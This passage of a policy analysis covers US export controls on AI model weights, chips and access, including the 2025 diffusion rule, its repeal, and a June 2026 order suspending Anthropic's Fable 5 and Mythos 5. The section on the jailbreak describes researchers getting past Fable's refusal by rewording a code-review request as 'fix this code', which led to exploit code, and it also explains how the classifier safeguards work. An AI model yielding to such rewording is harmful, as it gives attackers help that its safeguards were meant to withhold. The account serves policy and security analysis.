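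*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also makes a case for protecting weights that does not depend on a lasting American lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They warned that as AI systems capable of hacking or virology spread, rogue actors could more easily cause a catastrophe. They expected the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that sought dominance, but this threat would not deter terrorists. All nations therefore have an interest in keeping advanced AI out of terrorists' hands, according to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's summary of the strategy. It recommends that states track advanced chips, much as they restrict fissile material, and protect the weights of the most advanced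 models. This argument supports the security conditions more directly than it does refusing a licence to an Indian software company. It also gives China a reason to guard its own weights.

The ambitious aim was prominent in the administration's public statements. In the BIS announcement, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". To keep advanced training in the United States and certain partner countries, BIS would require companies that held a single approval for data centres worldwide to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips there. These companies could place no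 more than 7 percent in any other single country, and American companies would have to keep at least half in the United States.

Anthropic gave a fuller argument for a lasting lead in its comment of 29 April 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply with the rule. It expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic believed the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It urged the government to keep and tighten the rule to "extend and cement" the American lead.

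Most of the evidence in Anthropic's comment concerned chips. Anthropic argued that hardware controls would have a growing effect because American companies would keep getting better chips while Chinese companies had to use older ones. By 2027, training on the older chips could cost ten times as much as on the newer ones. According to an Epoch AI analysis that Anthropic cited, American developers had increased their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021, and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by a factor of 4.6 over three years.

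Anthropic took the slower Chinese growth as a sign that export controls had worked. The dates only partly support this, because the slowdown began in late 2021, almost a year before BIS restricted advanced chips in October 2022. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei and chipmaking machines may have contributed, but the 2022 restrictions can't have started the slowdown.

On weights, Anthropic asked only for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without specifying which. Its announcement of the comment, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), described the advantage in chips as the heart of its recommendations. The comment therefore strongly supports the 2025 rule as a whole, but offers much weaker support for its weight control.

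Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the rule. It sells access to closed models, and the rule would have limited the chips available to many foreign competitors without restricting Anthropic's API sales. In the comment, Anthropic wrote that a chip shortage was holding back American developers and that nobody could soon build enough infrastructure both in the United States and abroad. Limits on foreign buyers would have left more chips for American developers, including Anthropic. The company described its business in the comment but not what it stood to gain from the rule. Its interest is a reason to check the evidence closely, though it does not make the argument wrong.

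A rival can still train its own model, so the ambitious aim of a lasting lead would depend mainly on chips, research and money. Weight controls would help protect that lead by making it harder for rivals to obtain the weights. They can do more for the modest aim of delaying misuse and securing foreign copies, and could be worth having for that purpose even if China caught up a year later.

### Why supporters left open models out

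The rule's designers did not want it to discourage open publication. The White House stated that the rule would not inhibit the release of open weights "in any way", and Defense One described the exemption as an attempt to support open research. The administration was trying to control a small number of leading models. Raimondo told reporters that "the focus is on the frontier" (Stoddart 2025, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*).

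The same reasoning explains why the rule excluded closed models that open ones had overtaken. Supporters could also argue that this exclusion kept the rule up to date. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would in time have covered many unremarkable models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the exclusion would raise the threshold automatically as open models advanced, so BIS would not have to rewrite the rule each time. This suited the 2018 act, which calls for export rules that can adapt to new circumstances. But the act also calls for predictable rules, and companies would have found it hard to predict a threshold that depended on their competitors' next releases.

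The exclusion also meant that the control would protect a closed model only while it stayed ahead of open ones. Supporters who wanted to delay rivals could accept this, since they never expected to contain a capability permanently. It was a more serious problem for those who wanted a lasting American lead, because rivals could download any open model that caught up.

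## The case against the rule, and its rescission

BIS put the chip limits and the weight control into a single rule, so the two would be kept or rescinded together. Chip makers and cloud companies led the protest. They argued that the rule insulted allies, burdened American companies, and would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. Few of them openly argued that a government worried about advanced AI should control computing power but not weights, though this is close to the policy that replaced the rule.

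### Allies in the second group

The rule included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members as partner countries, and it left out 19 members of NATO. Companies based in Poland or Greece therefore faced limits on chips that companies based in Spain did not, and BIS would by default have denied them the weights of controlled models. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) also listed Mexico, Switzerland and Israel among the close partners that BIS had restricted.

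In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described visiting Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's Polish data centres with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. He wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why the United States had relegated them to the second tier, just as the Trump administration was pressing Europe to buy more American goods. According to GeekWire, his other examples included Singapore, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

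In choosing partners, BIS looked for governments that had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and for economies whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Opponents could not see how these criteria had produced the list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, asked why BIS had not used the country groups already in the EAR, two of which identify low-risk allies. In *America Last*, Ken Glueck (2025), an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, pointed out that the rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen, and that Switzerland and Poland had been on a leaked draft of the partner list a few weeks before BIS published the final list without them.

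This is a strong objection to this particular list, but a weaker one to having a list at all. Anthropic, which supported the rule, suggested letting countries move up a group if they had secure data centres and good export controls. BIS could have satisfied Poland that way without changing anything else in the rule.

### The burden on companies

Companies also objected to how BIS had written the rule. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Ten days before the rule was published, Oracle complained in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) that BIS had not consulted the industry. BIS invited comments after publication, but the Semiconductor Industry Association noted that the comment period would end on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. Comments could hardly have changed the rule before then.

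The association made several specific criticisms of the chip caps. Every country in the second group had the same cap of about 50,000 H100 chips, whatever its size, which would have given Luxembourg one chip for about every 14 inhabitants and India one for every 29,000. A single large cloud company could have used up a country's whole allowance and shut out its competitors. The caps could also have counted the same chip more than once, because unfinished chips often cross several borders during manufacturing. In the association's example, chips with a total processing performance of 0.9 million would have used up 2.7 million of the countries' allowances.

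Opponents and supporters disagreed about how hard the security conditions would be to meet. Heim expected the largest cloud companies to comply without much difficulty. Glueck said that no data centre abroad met the required standard, FedRAMP High, which the US government wrote for its own most sensitive unclassified data. The standard requires a data centre to be in a place under US jurisdiction, so a commercial site in Frankfurt could not qualify, however well its owner protected it. BIS would probably have had to waive this requirement, because otherwise its approval for sites abroad would have been useless, but companies could not plan on a waiver.

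Glueck also calculated that the limits for companies with a worldwide approval reduced the 143 countries in the second group to "three and a half". The rule let such a company place at most 25 percent of its computing power in the whole group and 7 percent in any one country, and 25 ÷ 7 is about 3.6. But the company could instead have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries, so Glueck's figure is roughly the number of countries where it could place the maximum share, not the number it could serve.

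### Losing buyers to Chinese suppliers

A buyer who cannot get American chips may buy chips from another country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a think tank, warned that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might prefer the one not threatening to cut them off. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, added that every dollar spent on a Chinese chip instead of an American one moves research money from the United States to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that customers would design their systems around other suppliers' products. They would then have a reason to keep buying those products even if BIS later relaxed the limits.

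Glueck concluded that American companies should "flood the global market" with their technology, leaving Chinese competitors without customers. In this view, restricting sales helps China, because foreign buyers would then fund the growth of a chip industry that Beijing would otherwise have to subsidise. Glueck still favoured keeping the latest chips out of China itself and said that American industry did not oppose stronger controls for that purpose.

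The argument depends on whether China had chips to sell, and evidence from early 2025 suggests that it had few. Heim had found only two models trained on Huawei chips among the 250 whose hardware was known. Anthropic wrote in its comment on the rule that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's best, and that only a fifth of the units of an earlier Huawei chip were made without defects. Glueck's response to this kind of evidence was that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That works for a buyer with plenty of electricity, but only if Huawei could make the extra chips.

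Chinese companies were better placed to sell cloud services. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited reports that Alibaba was expanding its range of AI models for overseas customers and that Huawei had opened a data centre in Egypt. But the rule still let American companies sell access to their models in almost every country, so claims that it would cut countries off were overstated. Glueck's claim that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 percent was also overstated, because BIS left the large US market unrestricted, let companies in partner countries keep buying chips, and gave most other countries an allowance.

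The two sides were partly arguing about different time periods, and the opponents' case is stronger over the longer one. China was investing heavily in its chip industry, and guaranteed foreign customers would have made that investment safer. A government that built its national data centres around Huawei in 2026 would not have switched back quickly.

### How little of the protest concerned weights

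BIS had received 67 public comments on the rule (docket BIS-2025-0001) by 17 May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association's eleven-page comment did not mention model weights. Anthropic, on the other side, gave them one clause in a long comment about chips, smuggling and stockpiling. Some comments took up broader questions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that countries with both the most advanced models and the capacity to use them widely would gain an edge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, discussed export controls in general in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), including how they might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development.

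Objections outside the docket were much the same. Trade associations wrote to the White House in December 2024, when they knew of the rule only through reports. Their letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), described it as a set of controls on chips and data-centre computers. Nvidia complained that BIS would control "even software", but neither its statement nor Glueck's two essays discussed weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), did note that the rule governed how companies could share AI capabilities as well as who could buy chips.

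ITIF's Daniel Castro was an exception. He called regulating closed models but not open ones a "counterproductive imbalance," because foreign competitors could avoid the burden by using open models.

Few companies complained about the weight control because few had much to lose from it. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses little if another company cannot send its weights to India. Oracle and Microsoft rent out computing power, and the chip limits threatened that business directly. The few developers with models near the threshold mostly wanted to keep their weights secret anyway, and BIS had not restricted their API sales. As a result, the Trump administration heard a great deal about the drawbacks of limiting chips and very little about the drawbacks or benefits of controlling weights. The companies' silence does not show that they supported the control.

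### The rescission, and eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged US diplomatic relations. These reasons matched the opponents' arguments about companies and allies, and none was specific to weights. BIS promised a replacement with a "bold, inclusive" approach to sharing American AI technology.

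The rule stayed in the regulations after the announcement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register to repeal the text. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that BIS planned to do so, but the agency took eighteen months to publish the notice.

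On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued three pieces of guidance on chips, but it offered no substitute for the control on model weights. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, another advised companies on how to prevent diversion, and the third explained how existing export law applied to China's own advanced chips.

ECCN 4E091 therefore stayed on the control list with a licence requirement that officials had been told not to enforce. An exporter could see that the entry covered its model and still not know whether it needed a licence. Relying on the announcement was probably safe, but an instruction to enforcement staff is easier to reverse than a regulation. The uncertainty mattered more as models grew. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Anthropic had cited, a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train in January 2025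 would pass the 10^26 threshold by the middle of that year.

Members of Congress pressed for a replacement but wanted different things from it. In a July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Representative Alford (2025) argued that the Biden rule would have helped China win the AI race and that a quick replacement would give American companies a stable environment. Two weeks later, Warren and Rounds asked the administration to keep the old rule's incentives for building computing power in the United States. Anthropic had warned against any pause in April, arguing that Chinese companies would use it to stockpile chips. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before BIS restricted them.

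BIS kept amending its chip rules in the meantime. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviewed licence applications for some chips. The rule did not amend the control list, so the entry for weights remained on it.

The uncertainty affected chips too, because the 2025 rule had restated some older BIS guidance along with its new requirements. Morrison Foerster wrote that it was unclear whether that guidance was still valid. One question was whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to receive advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed they did on 31 May 2026, a year after announcing the rescission, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

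### What BIS controls instead

BIS repealed the 2025 rule through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed ECCN 4E091, which left the foreign direct product rule for weights with nothing to cover. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the older foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so US export law still applies to those chips even if they are made in Taiwan.

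The new rule closes a gap in the chip controls. BIS had restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. BIS has held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule keeps that position and puts the licence requirement on the chips that supply the power.

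An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, which works out at

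12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

Suppose a data centre in Norway has 20,000 H100 chips and a Chinese developer wants to rent 2,000 of them. That is well above the threshold, so the company selling the chips to the data centre needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If the data centre's operator signs the rental contract after the chips have arrived, the operator needs the licence. BIS adds together the chips at sites that are networked to work as one, so 500 chips at each of two linked sites would also be above the threshold.

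BIS reviews these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Operators that were already supplying this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products a shopper sees, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), described the exemption as a "carve-out" for the large American cloud companies. The exemption fits the argument for spreading American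 systems, since it favours American operators over local ones. The new rule does less to answer the complaint that the 2025 rule insulted partners, because it singles out Singapore and Indonesia, which Smith had named among the countries the earlier rule treated badly.

Under the 2025 rule, the British company that wanted to host the fictional model Birch in Malaysia could have received the weights without a licence if it stored them securely. Now it needs a licence for new chips at the site, but the weights have no entry of their own on the control list. Birch's owner could also now send the weights to the Indian company in Bengaluru, an export that BIS would have presumptively refused under the rule. Other controls could still apply because of the recipient or its plans, and BIS can still send a company an is-informed letter, as it did in June 2026.

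The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the rule came during a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reported that the scandal renewed doubts about whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China.

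### Computing power or weights

BIS presented the removal of ECCN 4E091 as a formality completing the May 2025 decision. But the rest of the November rule suggests a good argument for controlling computing power instead of weights.

Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, install and power. Glueck wrote that the data centres used to train the most advanced models draw "so much power you can see them from Mars", and proposed that the government find out who controls these sites and who their customers are. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city. A government can find and inspect a site that size, but it has no comparable way to count the copies of a two-terabyte file of model weights.

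Every model also needs chips to run, so a limit on computing power affects a rival whether it stole the weights, downloaded an open model, distilled a competitor's or trained its own. A weight control applies only when a lawful owner sends a closed model abroad, which most owners avoid. BIS wrote that the November rule would keep certain chips from being used for "training or running" advanced models, so the rule could also limit how widely a rival uses a stolen model.

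The computing-power threshold is also easier to apply. A chip's total processing performance comes from its published specifications, and a data-centre operator can add up the chips it rents out. Under the 2025 rule, a developer might have had to estimate the computation needed for a training run that nobody had carried out, just to find out whether the rule covered a model. Buyers want new chips every year or two, so a government can adjust its limits with each generation, but it has only one chance to stop a set of weights from leaving the country.

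Supporters of the weight control can reply that the new threshold, like the 2025 rule's exemption for small chip orders, restricts training much more than use. A customer that rented 760 H100 chips, just under the threshold, would need more than ten years to train a model at the old weight threshold, but the same chips could hold 30 copies of the finished one-trillion-parameter model. The 25 or so chips needed for a single copy draw roughly as much power as half a dozen electric ovens, so they would be hard to detect from space. Thirty copies would not transform an economy, but they could be enough for a hacking unit or a secret weapons programme. BIS had named both dangers when it wrote the 2025 rule.

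The threshold will also permit more over time. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, those 760 chips could do the training in about a year. BIS can lower the threshold, but it must first notice the change and then persuade the companies that sell computing power to accept a tighter limit.

Counting chips does not show who is using them, either. The licence requirement depends on what the seller or the operator knows, and a Chinese buyer can hide behind a company registered somewhere else. Anthropic supported a worldwide licence requirement because smugglers could set up new companies in third countries faster than BIS could identify them. The exemption for recommender systems means the operator also has to know what its customer is computing, because the chips that rank products for an online shop can train a language model too.

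None of this supports dropping the limits on computing power. Supporters of the 2025 rule wanted both kinds of control, and the strongest reason to keep the control on weights was that it set security conditions for copies stored abroad. The November rule makes those copies more likely in some of the places that worry BIS most. An American cloud company can now ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Thailand without a licence if the exporter files the reports, and it will often want to run its best closed model on them. BIS will have a record of the chips, but the entry that tied the export of the weights to secure storage no longer exists.

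## The case for controlling access, and the June 2026 order

Controls on weights and computing power do not restrict ordinary use of a hosted model. The 2025 rule let customers in almost every country keep using the most advanced closed models through an API, and a hacking group could get the same access with a false name and a credit card. If the group uses the model to produce a working attack, keeping the weights on an American server does not protect the victims. A rival developer can also train its own model on the hosted model's answers without having the weights. On this argument, a government worried about misuse and imitation should require a licence for access itself.

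Andrew Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, saw policy moving in this direction. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he wrote that the most important strategic risks of advanced AI come from using a model rather than possessing it. But he saw a drawback in regulating use, because the provider has to monitor its customers and judge their intentions while relying on them for revenue.

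A government can also reverse a decision about access, because a provider can close an account in seconds and reopen it the next day. It can't do this once weights have gone abroad. The United States has tried controlling access once, on two of Anthropic's models, for 18 days in June 2026.

### Three letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

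At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Criminal penalties for breaking export law go up to twenty years in prison (Business Law Today, 2026).

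The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. BIS had exempted permanent employees of American companies when it wrote the weight control in 2025, but Lutnick made no exception for them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

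Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos in a second letter on 26 June, but Fable remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could supply Mythos without a licence to partners listed in an annex, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Business Law Today, more than one hundred American companies and government agencies were cleared.

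Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. Mythos had a short list of customers whom the government could examine one by one, whereas Fable was open to anyone who signed up. A licence that depends on the user's identity is much easier to operate for a product like Mythos.

In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the letter, which covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

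### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, the researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic wrote that in one case Fable also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

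The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the significance of the jailbreak and about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to his account, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused. According to CEPA, Anthropic said it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details, and that officials never genuinely asked for its cooperation.

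On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. In fuller tests later, Anthropic found that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the flaws described in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

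Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, so the results call for caution. The cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris also concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity, though she had received the research paper from Anthropic. Still, the company named the models and the task, so others could check the result, whereas the government published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

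The administration had a stronger argument than the Amazon report alone provided. Anthropic had written that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, could therefore have given Mythos's abilities to anyone with a Fable account. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find such a jailbreak eventually. An official who learned of a successful bypass three days after launch might reasonably have wondered whether a worse one would soon follow.

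The reported bypass gives only weak support for that fear. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. In the company's view, the Amazon researchers had got only slightly past them. Before launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

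After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A prompt as simple as "fix this code" would score high for ease of use and probably for discoverability, but low for added capability if weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that gives so much weight to what competitors' models can do, but the criterion makes sense because blocking one model does little to stop an attacker who can do the same thing with another.

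Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. That still leaves something for a patient attacker. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

Anthropic says the answers that do get through are too vague to help an attacker. A provider can also notice someone repeatedly trying the same trick and close the account. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such attempts. But the new classifier also interrupts more routine coding and debugging by honest users.

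GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, so some observers suspected a political motive. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. These events don't establish why Lutnick acted, but his motive would have mattered less if the government had applied a published standard to every developer.

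### Whether access is an export

The order was lawful only if the EAR covered the models and letting a foreigner use them counted as an export. Commerce had not taken either position before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence for an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

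Neither Canada nor Britain is one of those countries. Commerce could answer that a restriction limited to China would be useless because a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up from anywhere, behind a front company or a disguised internet address. Anthropic had made a similar argument in 2025 for worldwide chip licences. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that BIS had normally used is-informed letters for sales to particular companies, many of them in China.

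On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one. That may be right for letters under 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817.

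Export law fits model weights better than it fits access to a model. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the weights the clearest example of controlled technology in a hosted model. But API users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign engineers inside Anthropic. The 2018 act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's order named the models themselves, and he did not identify another item.

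The greater difficulty is that BIS had told companies for years that remote use was not an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt with customers who used computing power or software over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* summarises the resulting position as allowing a company to host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Someone typing questions into Fable seems to meet those conditions. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

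Commerce could argue that AI models differ from ordinary software because of distillation. If a foreign company can build an imitation from a model's answers, access may eventually give it much of what the weights would. The Harvard Law Review essay tests this argument against the EAR's treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which people mostly can't. Giving a foreigner source code inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable one.

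Rozenshtein suggested a different route, which treats the model's answer as the controlled technology. If a foreign user asks a model how to build a hacking tool that is on the control list, and the model replies with usable instructions, the reply may be information necessary to develop a controlled item. The user has plainly received that information, so this route avoids the question of whether the model itself has been transferred.

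That theory would support a narrower order than Lutnick's. Commerce could require providers to withhold specified kinds of answers from foreign users, some of which providers already try to filter. To justify blocking a whole model, Commerce would have to show that the filters do not work well enough, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review added that Lutnick's order did not mention outputs, and that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

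Anthropic had a possible defence in the exclusion for published technology. The company keeps the weights and code secret, so on the usual reading it has published neither. But if access alone releases the technology, as Commerce's position implies, then Anthropic had been releasing Fable's technology to anyone who signed up, which begins to look like publication. Commerce would need to explain why giving that access releases the technology without publishing it.

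In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treated it as a sign that existing law does not authorize such regulation. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to show that a hosted model is an item subject to the EAR.

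The rule BIS issued later, in November, is harder to reconcile with the June order. It regulated the shipment of chips to the data centre, but if BIS had been confident that remote use was an export, it could have regulated their rental directly.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban some cloud services to Russia, but the act protects "informational materials", and Fable's answers arguably qualify.

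Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, in a case that might have settled some of this. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company asked the court to set aside the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

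Lutnick withdrew the control a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court never ruled on whether access is an export. Another order of the same length could easily end before a court rules, since Legion needed 11 days to file, which left only seven for a ruling.

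### What the shutdown stopped, and what it cost

The order showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. Anthropic received the letter less than seven hours before midnight, and by midnight it had withdrawn a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Controls on weights could not withdraw copies already abroad. If testers had found a universal jailbreak that week and criminals had been using it to attack hospitals, switching the model off the same evening would have been very valuable.

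Anthropic acted quickly largely because it did not try to sort its users by citizenship. Companies that sell access to AI models usually know a user's email address, payment method and internet address. None of these proves citizenship, and users can disguise their internet address with a commercial privacy service. The R Street Institute pointed out that an American could also query the model lawfully and forward the answers to a foreigner. Demanding passports would burden honest customers, and a foreign intelligence service could borrow or forge one.

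Nationality was a poor guide to the danger. An American criminal could do as much harm with a jailbreak as a foreign one, and a licence requirement for foreigners would have left the American's access intact if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

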